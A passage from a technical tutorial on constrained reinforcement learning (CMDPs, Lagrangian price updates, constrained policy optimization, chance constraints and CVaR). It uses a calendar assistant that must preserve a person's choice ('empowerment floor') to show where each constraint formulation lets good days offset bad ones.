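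### Some people's options can pay for other people's

The expected total is also an average over starting situations. Suppose half the assistant's users have busy calendars, half have quiet ones, and nobody ever switches. The rewards for busy people are as before. For quiet people, leaving earns 2 points, narrowing 4 and deciding 8. Each bit of empowerment then lowers the reward by at least 4 points for a busy person and at least 3 for a quiet one. The best policy leaves quiet people four slots to choose from every day and always decides for busy people. The average is 1 bit, and the assistant earns 6 points per person per day. If each person had to have an average of 1 bit, it would earn 5.5.

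Such a policy also depends on the mix of people. If three-quarters of the people in deployment are busy, the average falls to 0.5 bits, even though the assistant has not changed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example of how the best policy changes with the mix. In a left-hand state, moving right adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, which must be at least zero on average. Staying on the left adds nothing to either, and staying on the right adds 1 to both. If only the first step counts and at most half of the runs start on the left, the assistant should always move right from there. It should move a third of the time when three-quarters of the runs start on the left, and never when all of them do.

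Tercan and Ozay point out that a CMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, generally has no single policy that is best for every starting state. A policy that depends on the starting state would avoid the difficulty, but they reject this as intractable when there are many states, because it means solving a separate problem for each one. Instead they solve the problem for one distribution of starting states and use the solution to calculate upper bounds on the best reward under any other distribution, so a designer can judge whether the existing policy is still good enough. Yang and colleagues also average over starting states, but they do so to measure a bystander's empowerment, not to set a floor on it. A high average could likewise hide starting states in which the bystander has very little.

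*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that, with this averaging, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from wherever the plan has led. This can happen in long-run problems where a run can settle into one of several parts of the world and stay there. In the busy calendar example, always deciding fails a floor of 1 bit once the assistant knows that it serves a busy person. The plan was acceptable only because the assistant might have served a quiet person instead. The paper adds that the problem disappears when the limit has to hold along each run that actually happens.

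### Repairs within the same framework

The most direct fix is to replace the floor on the mean with a limit on the discounted shortfall, so that days with four slots no longer make up for days with none. If the limit allows an average shortfall of 0.1 bits a day, the best calendar assistant decides on a tenth of the days and narrows on the rest, for a reward of 5.5. It never offers four slots, because the second bit doesn't reduce the shortfall. But discounting still lets the assistant concentrate the shortfall. It could narrow for 230 days and decide every day after that, because those days carry less than 10 of the total discounted weight of 100.

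Only a limit of zero removes this freedom, and the assistant then narrows every day. A limit of zero also causes difficulty for some training methods. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a designer can replace limits with penalties in the reward without changing the optimal value, if some policy beats every limit by a positive amount. No policy has a shortfall below zero, so a limit of zero never meets this condition.

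Another fix is to apply the floor to the long-run average without discounting. The 69-day plan then fails because its long-run average is 0 bits. However, no finite period affects this average, so the assistant could make the decisions itself for the first thousand days, offer four slots afterwards, and still meet the floor.

Designers can also set a separate floor for each period or state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a version in which the expected cost must stay within a limit at every step. Applied to empowerment, this requires an average of at least 1 bit on each day taken alone, so good days cannot pay for bad ones. A separate floor for each state still fits the linear program:

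Σ ρ(s, a) · (e(s, a) − b) ≥ 0 for every state s, summed over actions a

This constraint protects the busy people because the quiet people's bits of empowerment no longer count towards the busy people's floor. Neither repair rules out the coin toss, since each still averages over what the assistant might do. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter version, in which the limit must hold at every step with probability 1. In the calendar example, this version amounts to removing "decide" from the assistant's list of actions.

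| Requirement, for one person's calendar | Best reward a day | A case it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted mean of at least 1 bit | 6 | Four slots for 69 days, then no say |
| Long-run mean of at least 1 bit | 6 | No say for 1,000 days, then four slots |
| Mean of at least 1 bit on each day | 6 | One coin toss on day 1 settles every day |
| Discounted shortfall of at most 0.1 bits a day | 5.5 | Two slots for 230 days, then no say |
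| No shortfall on any day | 5 | No day below two slots |

The cases in the right-hand column need not be the best policies, only policies that meet the requirement.

### What the person can rely on

If the designer solves the program exactly, and the transition probabilities, person model, mix of starting states and empowerment signal are all correct, the policy keeps the expected discounted total of empowerment at or above B and earns as much reward as any policy that does so. This guarantee applies to the average over many imagined runs. A person has only one run, and how close it comes to the average depends on how the assistant randomizes.

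With a fresh coin toss every day, the person's discounted total is 100 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and any given week has a 1 in 128 chance of containing no day with a choice. If the assistant instead tosses one coin when it sets up the calendar and keeps to the result, half of all people get 200 bits and the other half get 0. The expected total is again 100 bits and the occupancy measure is identical, so both assistants satisfy the same constraints on visits. The division formula gives the daily toss, unless the assistant reaches the random choice only once, as when it decides whether to take over a calendar for good. In that case the formula gives the single toss.

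Some training methods similarly end by drawing one policy at random from a collection. Lu, Lin and colleagues warn in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) that the guarantee then holds only on average over the draw, and that any single policy may violate the limits significantly.

The CMDP defines the best final policy but not how the assistant reaches it. A designer who knows all the probabilities can solve the program on a computer without exposing anyone to bad policies, but an assistant that learns on the person's real calendar may try bad policies on them along the way. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the common methods for solving constrained problems generally do not guarantee that the limits hold during learning.

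Their own method uses estimates from trial runs to choose each update so that the next policy should still meet the limit. They prove that if the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability every later one violates it by at most a small amount, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. A designer can cancel the violation by raising the floor by that amount from the start. The researchers tested the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, not on an assistant with an empowerment floor. A calendar assistant could start from "leave", which meets the floor easily. But the guarantee covers each policy's expected total, so even during this safer training the person could have no say on half the days.

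## Lagrangian relaxation: training with an adjustable price on shortfall

An assistant that learns by trial and error has no table of transition probabilities to put into a linear program, and standard training algorithms maximize a single number. Lagrangian relaxation includes the floor in that number. It subtracts an amount, called the price, for each bit by which the person's average empowerment is below the floor, and adds the same amount for each bit above it. The training program raises the price while the average is below the floor and lowers it while the average is above.

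### From a floor to a price

Let V(π) be the average reward a day under policy π, and E(π) the person's average empowerment a day. With discounting, these are the discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ. The floor requires E(π) ≥ b, and the Lagrangian combines the two averages:

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ · (E(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is measured in points of reward per bit. For a fixed λ, the term λ · b is constant, so the policy that maximizes L collects the most r(s, a) + λ · e(s, a). This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any algorithm that can train an unconstrained assistant applies to it.

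The highest value that L can reach at a given price is the dual function D(λ). A policy that meets the floor has E(π) − b ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. D(λ) therefore cannot be lower than the best reward under the floor, and every price gives an upper bound on that reward. The best price, λ*, gives the lowest bound. D is the maximum of many straight lines in λ, which makes it convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope at λ is E(π) − b for the best policy at that price, which the program can measure by running the policy. This gives the primal-dual loop:

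1. Improve the policy on the reward r + λ · e.
2. Run the policy and measure the person's average empowerment E.
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ − η · (E − b)), where η is a step size.
4. Return to step 1.

The Lunar Lander bonus had the same form as step 1, but the researchers chose its weight by hand, whereas the loop adjusts the weight automatically. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the weight settles at a value ten times higher, though it takes longer to get there.

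### When a price can replace the floor

The lowest bound D(λ*) might still be higher than the best reward that any policy earns while meeting the floor, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the best policies that meet the floor are also among the best policies at the price λ*. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero when the rewards and the constrained quantity are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the floor.

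Their proof uses the curve of best reward against the height of the floor. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two floors gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and empowerment are the averages of the first two. The best reward for a floor halfway between is therefore at least the average of the two rewards, so the curve is concave. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at the designer's floor and never dips below it, and the slope of that line is −λ*. In the appointment example, the curve is 10 − 4b for floors b between 0 and 2 bits, so the right price λ* is 4 points per bit.

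The proof holds only if the empowerment of a mixture of modes equals the average of the modes' empowerments, so the theorem covers an assistant that announces its mode but not one that mixes modes secretly.

Strict feasibility also limits how high the right price can be. Suppose a policy exceeds the floor by z bits and earns a reward V₀. Its Lagrangian at λ* is V₀ + λ* · z, which cannot exceed the best reward P*, so

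λ* ≤ (P* − V₀) / z

In the calendar example, "leave" exceeds the floor by 1 bit and earns 2 points, while the best reward is 6, so the price is at most (6 − 2)/1 = 4, and this bound is exact. The bound grows as the spare empowerment z shrinks, and if no policy meets the floor, the loop raises the price without limit.

The policy class must also be rich enough. Paternain and colleagues measure richness by ε, the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of an ideal policy and those of the closest policy the network can represent. The optimal value of the dual problem is then below the true optimum by at most a multiple of ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. They add that many common networks do not satisfy the richness assumption because they output only the mean and variance of a bell curve. If the calendar's modes lay on a scale from "decide" to "leave", with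 "narrow" in between, such a network could not put half the probability on each end and none on "narrow".

The failure is clearer when the policy class allows no randomness. At the best price, the relaxed problem still has a value of 6 points a day for the calendar assistant, but the best deterministic rule that meets the floor always narrows and earns 5, leaving a gap of 1. In a small grid world, Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved step 1 exactly, the gap almost vanished. The gap widened when they made the agent treat large blocks of squares alike, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

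### The price settles but the policy does not

At price λ, "leave" is worth 2 + 2λ to the calendar assistant, "narrow" is worth 5 + λ, and "decide" is worth 10. "Decide" is best when the price is below 4, and "leave" is best when it is above 4. "Narrow" is never best, because it is always worth 1 point less than the average of the other two.

If the price starts at 0 with a step size of 0.3, and the program finds the best policy in every round, the assistant decides for 14 rounds while the price climbs from 0 to 3.9. When the price reaches 4.2, the assistant leaves every appointment to the person. Empowerment is then 1 bit above the floor, so the price falls back to 3.9 and the assistant decides again. The loop then alternates between these two policies forever. Depending on when the designer stops training, the assistant leaves the person either 0 bits every day or 2 bits every day.

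The price stays near 4, so the dual function stays near its optimum of 6. It is 6.1 at a price of 3.9 and 6.2 at 4.2. Paternain and colleagues prove that their loop brings the dual function close to its optimum, but the current policy can still be far from the best one. A smaller step size would not fix this. With a step of 0.001, the price would stay within 0.001 of 4, but the policy would still switch between 0 and 2 bits.

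Over the alternating rounds, the surplus on "leave" cancels the deficit on "decide", so the person has 1 bit on average, with a mean shortfall of 0.5 bits. To prevent this cancellation, a designer can put the price on the shortfall itself and set the allowed shortfall to zero. "Decide" is then worth 10 − λ and "narrow" is worth 5. With the same step size, the price climbs to 5.1 in 17 rounds, and the assistant narrows from then on, which is the right policy. But the shortfall is never negative, so the price can never fall. If measurement noise exaggerates the shortfall in some rounds, the extra increase in the price is permanent.

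Even the right price may not pick out the right policy, because other policies can be worth the same at that price. At a price of 4, "leave", "decide" and every random mix of the two are worth exactly the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such ties are common. Any single price poses an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic best policy. So whenever the floor requires a random policy, several policies must tie at the right price.

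They illustrate the point with a monitoring robot that moves between a hub and two regions. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

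No pair of prices leads the robot to this solution. If visits to both regions are worth less than a visit to the hub, the robot returns to the hub at every second step. If one region is worth more than the hub and the other region, the robot stays there permanently. If all three are worth the same, every policy is equally good, including ones that never visit the second region.

### Averages over training and the last policy

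Average empowerment over training does meet the floor in the long run. Each round adds η · (b − E) to the price λ, or sets λ to zero if it would otherwise become negative. If λ starts at 0, the sum of b − E over T rounds is therefore at most the final λ divided by η. In the calendar example, the sum after 1,000 rounds is 4.2 / 0.3 = 14 bits, so average empowerment is 0.014 bits below the 1-bit floor.

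This is the basis of guarantees for the mixture policy. In the example, drawing a policy at random from those seen in training gives "decide" with a probability of 50.7% and "leave" with 49.3%. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead would give a coin toss each day, which is better for the person. With neural networks, though, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues know of no practical way to represent such an average except storing the weights of every network produced during training.

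Several research groups have therefore looked for algorithms whose last iterate meets the limits. One remedy, entropy regularization, rewards the assistant for being unpredictable by adding to the objective a temperature τ times the entropy of the policy's choices. The best policy at a given price is then unique, and it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(value / τ). At a temperature of 1 and a price of 4, the three modes have values 10, 9 and 10, so the calendar assistant leaves on 42.2% of days, narrows on 15.5% and decides on 42.2%. The person has exactly 1 bit of empowerment on average, and the reward is about 5.84 instead of 6.

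The loop also converges now. Near the right price, each round with a step size of 0.3 removes about a quarter of the remaining error. Lowering the temperature reduces the loss of reward but makes the policy more sensitive to the price. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is negligible, but with a step size of 0.3 the loop ends up alternating between about 0.14 and 1.86 bits. It converges only with a step size below 0.2.

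Both difficulties affect how long training takes. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu and colleagues analyse this approach with a small added penalty on large multipliers. They bound the number of policy-gradient evaluations (calculations of how to change the policy) needed to bring the reward within about ε of the optimum and the violation down to about ε. The bound grows as 1/ε² if the program almost completely solves the problem at each price. Practitioners prefer to take a single policy step between price changes, which raises the bound to 1/ε⁵, or to 1/ε^3.5 if the program starts from a careful solution to the problem at the initial price. Taking more policy steps per price change brings the exponent closer to 2.

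A designer who trains an assistant on real interactions also has to estimate everything from samples. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of 1/ε⁶ on the number of episodes for small worlds, improving on the previous bound of 1/ε¹⁴ for the same kind of method. They also extend the result to large worlds whose rewards and transitions have a simple enough structure.

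| How the last policy arises | Unit of work | Growth of the bound | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, each price almost solved | gradient evaluation | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Entropy bonus, one policy step per price | gradient evaluation | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, after a careful first solution | gradient evaluation | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
| Learning in an unknown small world | episode | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |

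The bounds leave out logarithmic factors and constants, which can be large when γ is close to 1 or little spare empowerment is available. All four assume strict feasibility. They describe worst cases and still allow a violation of about ε, which the designer can offset by training with a slightly higher floor. They also apply only to the policy's average, so the calendar assistant with the entropy bonus satisfies them even though the person has no say on 42% of days.

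### Keeping the price running after deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and make the switching part of the deployed assistant. They treat the multiplier (the price) as part of the state. During training, the program samples many prices instead of updating one, and the network learns the best action for each pair of state and price. After deployment, the network's weights stay fixed, but the assistant measures the constrained quantity over a period, updates the price by the same rule as in step 3, and acts on the new price.

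They prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with probability 1 in a single run, not only in expectation. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and a network that has learned the best policy for every price. The reward is within η · B² / 2 of the optimum, where B is the most that a single step can differ from the limit. For the calendar, with η at 0.3 and B at 1 bit, the loss is at most 0.15 points a day.

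A simulated robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. In the three-place version, the method was compared with an ordinary primal-dual run that keeps learning. That run also switched policies, but about 8,000 rollouts after the price had crossed the threshold, because the network had to relearn the other behaviour each time. During that delay, the price overshot further and the violations grew larger.

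For the calendar, the deployed assistant alternates between "leave" and "decide". If the price starts at 4.2, the person chooses on the first day, the assistant decides on the second, and the person's running total never falls behind the floor, which a daily coin toss can't guarantee. The published algorithm starts the price at 0, so the assistant would decide every day for the first 14 days, or for about 400 days with a step size of 0.01.

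A price that keeps updating can also prevent quiet people's extra options from offsetting busy people's shortfall. If the assistant updates a separate price for each person from that person's calendar, the price settles around 4 for a busy person and 3 for a quiet one, and each person averages 1 bit of empowerment.

The price depends on past shortfalls and surpluses, so the assistant can use an earlier surplus to offset a later shortfall. Suppose that "decide" has no advantage for two weeks, say because the person is on holiday. The assistant leaves every choice to them, and the price drops from 4.2 to 0. When work resumes, the assistant decides 14 days in a row before the price is high enough to stop it. Because the price cannot go below zero, a longer holiday would not lengthen this stretch. A larger step size would shorten it but might reduce reward. The assistant also has to measure the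 person's empowerment for as long as it is in use, and an overestimate lowers the price just as real options would.

### Constrained policy optimization and better controllers

Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, avoids a slowly adjusting price. At every update it approximates the reward and the constraint by straight lines around the current policy. It then looks for the best new policy that satisfies the approximate constraint and stays within a trust region, a limit δ on how far the policy may move. If the current policy meets the constraint, the next one violates it by at most

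√(2δ) · γ · C / (1 − γ)²

where C is the largest expected advantage or disadvantage, in the constrained quantity, of the new policy's actions in any state. This was a guarantee for each policy during training and not just for an average. With a typical δ of 0.01, γ at 0.99 and C at 1 bit, however, the bound comes to about 1,400 bits, compared with a floor of 100 bits for the whole discounted total. It therefore rules out nothing in the appointment example. The method is also expensive, because each update solves a large system of equations that describes how the policy responds to changes in its weights. It remains a common yardstick for newer methods.

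Most later work kept the price and tried to control it better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the ordinary price update as an integral controller, which reacts only to the sum of past errors. In the calendar example, such a controller swings back and forth when the policy changes gradually. A common training step adds an amount proportional to 2λ − 8 to the log-odds of leaving rather than deciding, so the price λ sets how fast the policy changes. While the price is above 4, the assistant keeps moving towards "leave", even after the person has more than 1 bit. By the time the price is back at 4, the policy is far past the balance point, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The swings don't die out, like those of a weight on a frictionless spring.

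A PID controller, which Adam Stooke and colleagues brought to this problem in 2020, supplies the friction. With g = b − E for the current gap, it sets the price to

λ = max(0, K_p · g + K_i · (sum of past gaps) + K_d · (latest change in g))

The first term lowers the price as soon as the person has more than 1 bit, and the last term reacts to whether their empowerment is rising or falling. If the policy changes gradually, these terms let the price and the policy settle together. They don't help a program that jumps to the best policy in every round, because no price makes a policy with exactly 1 bit the only best one. The three coefficients also need tuning for each task.

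Zhang and colleagues replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from engineering. ADRC continually estimates whatever is disturbing the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the price to compensate. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a temporary one that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly. They tested the method on simulated vehicles that push a box or drive to a goal, under a limit on the cost of unsafe contact and positions. PPO, TRPO and TD3 are standard algorithms for training the policy, and the table gives the share of training during which the cost was over the limit.

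| Algorithm and task | Ordinary price | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing car to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car to a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC performed best in each row, but even in its best result the agent was over the limit for more than a quarter of training. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for every controller when PPO was used on the racing task. The violation rate on that task fell from 70% to 20% as one coefficient went from 1 to 0.01, so tuning still matters. After training, PPO on a simulated swimmer exceeded the limit 14% of the time with ADRC and 28% of the time with PID.

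The temporary limit would be a poor choice for an assistant that learns by interacting with a real person. If the person starts with no empowerment, the limit also starts at 0 bits. With the coefficient that worked best for TRPO on the racing task, it would reach only about 0.6 bits after 20 time units.

Another way to add friction is the augmented Lagrangian, which penalizes both the violation and its square. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which the policy effectively faces the price λ + β · (b − E(π)), where β sets the penalty's strength. Because this price depends on the policy's average, a random policy can be the unique best choice. With β = 1 and λ = 3.9, the best calendar policy gives the person 0.9 bits by leaving on 45% of days. The update halves the error of λ in every round, and the last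 policy approaches the fair coin toss, which gives 1 bit and the full 6 points.

However, step 1 no longer has a fixed reward and is harder to solve. Lu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² price updates are enough if a solver handles step 1 accurately, but their complete algorithm needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On simulated robots, the algorithm performed similarly to constrained policy optimization and to PPO with an ordinary price.

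*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines a squared penalty with a damping term like the derivative term in PID control. Its most demanding simulation is a walking four-legged robot whose joints may exceed limits on position, speed and torque in only a small share of time steps. Plain PPO exceeded the position limit in 8.3% of steps, above the allowed 1%. PPO-EAL exceeded it in 0.84% and also met the other two requirements. PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier met all three too, with a reward of 27.07 against PPO-EAL's 27.59, so the improvement is small here.

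Across five random seeds, several runs without damping broke the torque requirement. The method's theory requires a sufficiently large penalty, but the researchers used a small one. When they made it 50 or 100 times larger, some requirements were violated again, probably because the penalty amplified noise in the estimates. Raising the penalty to protect a person more firmly could therefore weaken the protection.

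### What the person goes through during learning

Many theoretical papers bound the total violation during learning, which can be defined in two ways. One total sums b − E over all T rounds, so rounds where E is above b can cancel rounds where it is below. The other sums only the positive values of b − E. If either total grows more slowly than T, the corresponding average violation per round approaches zero.

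Suppose that each round of the calendar's loop is a day in a person's life. After 1,000 days of training without the entropy bonus, the first total is 14 bits. The second is 507 bits, because the person has had no say on 507 days. However long training lasts, the first total stays at 13 or 14 bits, while the second grows by half a bit a day. A theorem about the first total therefore gives the person little protection.

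The loop does much better when it settles. With the entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, the policies approach 1 bit from below without overshooting, and both totals then level off at 4 / 0.3, or about 13.3 bits. If the price starts at 8 instead, the policies approach 1 bit from above, and no policy in the run averages less than the floor.

To justify starting the price at 8, the designer must already know a safe policy. "Leave" earns 2 points and exceeds the floor by 1 bit, and no policy earns more than 10, so the right price is at most (10 − 2) / 1 = 8. The example also assumes that the program finds the best policy for each price before the person encounters it. An assistant that starts with no knowledge must first learn which modes leave the person any options.

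Without such knowledge, no algorithm can promise zero violation from the first day. Suppose the assistant has two modes, one that offers two slots and one that offers none, and doesn't know which is which. If it picks the first mode with probability p, the person has p bits of empowerment if that mode offers the slots and 1 − p bits if the other one does. These can't both reach the floor of 1 bit, so any choice of p violates the floor in at least one of the two cases.

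Starting from a known safe policy with spare empowerment lets an agent explore while keeping its average empowerment at or above the floor. If "leave" is known to give 2 bits, the calendar assistant can try an unknown mode on up to half of all days, and the average stays at 1 bit or more even if the new mode gives none. If it starts from "narrow", which meets the floor exactly, it cannot try anything that might give less. The safer training method of Mestres and colleagues needs a safe starting policy for the same reason.

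Ruling out trial days on which the person has no say requires a filter on individual actions, because a penalty only lowers the assistant's reward for such days.

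## Limits on bad outcomes: chance constraints, CVaR and hard budgets

A floor on average empowerment, and the penalty that enforces it during training, both let good episodes make up for bad ones. A designer can instead limit how often bad episodes happen (a chance constraint), how bad they are on average (CVaR), or how much shortfall can build up over a fixed period (a hard budget). Researchers have tested such limits on purchase prices, battery use and contact with obstacles, but apparently not on a person's empowerment.

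### Which quantity to limit

Each of these limits applies to a random quantity X, which the designer chooses. X can be the person's empowerment on a single day, their total empowerment over an episode (a fixed period, such as ten working days), or their lowest empowerment during an episode.

Suppose the calendar assistant decides on a random 10% of days and narrows on the others. The person's empowerment falls below 1 bit on 10% of days, and their ten-day total averages 9 bits. But 65% of ten-day episodes contain at least one day without a say, because the chance of having a say on all ten days is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A designer who sets a 10% limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to days or to episodes.

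With discounting, a limit on single days has the same loophole as a limit on the discounted shortfall, because distant days hardly count. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) drops the discount and measures the worst outcomes over an endless run. Its method learns from one continuing run in a world with finitely many states, but it minimizes the cost of the worst outcomes rather than holding that cost to a limit. Like the long-run average, this measure is unaffected by what happens in any finite period.

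### Counting the bad outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability of falling below the floor:

P(X < b) ≤ δ

If X is the person's empowerment on a single day, b is 1 bit and δ is 10%, the best calendar assistant decides on 10% of days, leaving the person 0 bits, and narrows on the rest. It earns 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 5 = 5.5 points a day. The average floor allows 6 points a day but leaves the person no say on half the days.

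The chance constraint doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on how many days fall short, not on how far. Suppose the assistant has a fourth mode, "suggest", which leaves the person 0.5 bits and earns 8 points. Under the chance constraint, a "suggest" day uses up as much of the allowance as a "decide" day and earns less, so the assistant still uses "decide". Under a limit of 0.1 bits on the average daily shortfall, it would use "suggest" on 20% of days and "narrow" on the rest, earning an average of 5.6 points. The person would then fall short twice as often but would always keep some say.

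The same thing happens over an episode. If X is the lowest value over ten days, then once the assistant has taken one decision away from the person, taking more does not lower X any further. Its best policy is to decide all ten appointments in a tenth of the episodes and narrow the person's options every day in the rest. This also earns 5.5 a day, but the bad days now come ten in a row.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

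Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, accounts for how bad the bad outcomes are as well as how often they occur. For a quantity that should stay high, it is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A floor on CVaR requires this average to be at least b.

If the assistant decides on 10% of days and narrows the choice on the others, half the days in the worst fifth have 0 bits of empowerment and half have 1 bit, so the CVaR is 0.5 bits. To raise it to 1 bit, the assistant must either stop deciding or offset the "decide" days with better days in the worst fifth. If it still decided on 10% of days, it would have to leave the choice open on all the others, and would earn only 2.8 points a day. Its best policy is to narrow the choice every day, which earns 5 points a day, the same as under a floor that always holds.

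The choice of X matters here too. The next table gives the highest reward per day over ten-day episodes for an assistant that remembers what it has done so far. The floor is 1 bit for a single day or the lowest day, and 10 bits for the total.

| Quantity X | Average of X meets the floor | X is below the floor at most 10% of the time | Worst fifth of X averages the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment on a single day | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
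| Ten-day total | 6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Lowest day in ten | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

A chance constraint on the total is looser than a floor on the average. Under it, the assistant earns 6.4 by alternating between leaving and deciding in 90% of episodes and deciding everything in the rest. A CVaR floor on the total rules out the episodes in which the assistant decides everything, but it still allows the alternation, which gives a total of exactly 10 bits in every episode. Limiting the worst outcomes therefore protects single days only if X refers to single days or to the lowest one.

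### Turning CVaR into something an assistant can learn

The worst fifth of outcomes changes whenever the policy changes, which makes CVaR awkward to train on directly. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids sorting the outcomes. For the lower tail it reads:

CVaR = max over t of ( t − E[(t − X)⁺] / α )

Here (t − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls below t, or zero if X is above t. As t rises, the expression grows while less than a share α of outcomes lie below t, then shrinks. It reaches its maximum when t is the boundary of the worst share α of outcomes. For the assistant that decides on 10% of days and narrows on the rest, with α at 20%, t = 1 gives 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, as before.

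Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built the first widely used learning algorithms on this formula. They worked with costs that should stay low. For an empowerment floor, each round of their simplest algorithm would go as follows:

1. Run the current policy for many episodes and record X for each.
2. Raise t if X was below t in less than a share α of the episodes, and lower it if in more.
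3. Change the policy to earn more reward minus λ · (t − X)⁺ / α, where λ is the price.
4. Raise λ if t minus the average of (t − X)⁺ / α is below the floor, and lower it otherwise.

The threshold t changes fastest, the policy more slowly and the price slowest, so that each can treat the slower ones as fixed.

When X is an episode's total empowerment, the policy must also depend on the total so far. Suppose t is 10 bits and one day is left. The assistant can decide the last appointment without penalty if the person has already had 10 bits, but if they have had only 9, deciding leaves them 1 bit short. Chow and colleagues therefore add a number y to the state. Here y would start at t and fall each day by that day's empowerment, and with discounting the program also divides it by γ at each step. The penalty at the end of the episode depends only on y, so for a given t and λ the problem becomes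 an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When X is the lowest day's empowerment, the state must instead include the lowest empowerment so far. When X is a single day's empowerment, the state needs no extra number, because (t − e)⁺ is already a penalty for each step.

Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. No small change would improve a locally optimal policy, though a very different one might be better. The guarantee covers only the result of unlimited training, not the policies during training.

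They tested the algorithms on a simulated buyer who must buy an item within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with 65% probability and otherwise halves, and waiting adds a small cost. One version had to keep the cost below 3 in at least 95% of runs, and another had to keep the average cost in the worst 5% of runs at 3 or less. The table shows the results over 10,000 simulated runs for algorithms that update the policy at every step.

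| Limit during training | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The chance-constrained buyer met its limit, but its worst runs cost more than those of the buyer with no limit. This did not happen with every algorithm. When the program learned from whole runs, the chance constraint brought the worst 5% down to 2.06, with an average cost of 1.99.

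Another test is closer to enforcing a minimum, because it limits how low a quantity can fall. A program chose which kind of advertisement to show to simulated visitors, who returned up to 15 times. The simulator was trained on data from a company's website. The program had to keep the average number of clicks for the worst 5% of visitors at 0.12 or more. With the method that learns from whole runs, this average rose from 0.04 to 0.13, while the average over all visitors fell from 0.40 to 0.29.

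### Rare events are hard to measure

Training used 500,000 simulated episodes in the first test and a million in the second. Numbers this large are hard to avoid when the limit concerns rare events. If 1% of episodes fall below the floor, 37% of 100-episode batches will contain no bad episode, and those batches give no information about how to make bad episodes rarer.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, work out how the error grows, using the relative variance (the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value). When the program estimates the probability p of a violation by counting violations over N episodes, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN), so estimating a probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 episodes. For CVaR, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(αN), because only the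 worst share α of episodes affects the estimate.

The training signal for the policy has the same weakness. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term for the quantiles of the outcomes, so every episode contributes to learning. It reports better sample efficiency and good policies in some tests where other methods failed.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the rare events altogether with Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a bad outcome using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of X. For a floor b below the mean it reads:

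P(X ≤ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (μ − b)²)

To keep this below δ, the mean must exceed the floor by √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations, which is 3 for a limit of 10% and 7 for a limit of 2%. Every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance. The constraint is conservative because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. The calendar assistant could not use its 10% allowance, because any "decide" days would add so much variance that it would have to choose "leave" on nearly all the remaining days. It does best to choose "narrow" every day, which earns 5 points instead of 5.5.

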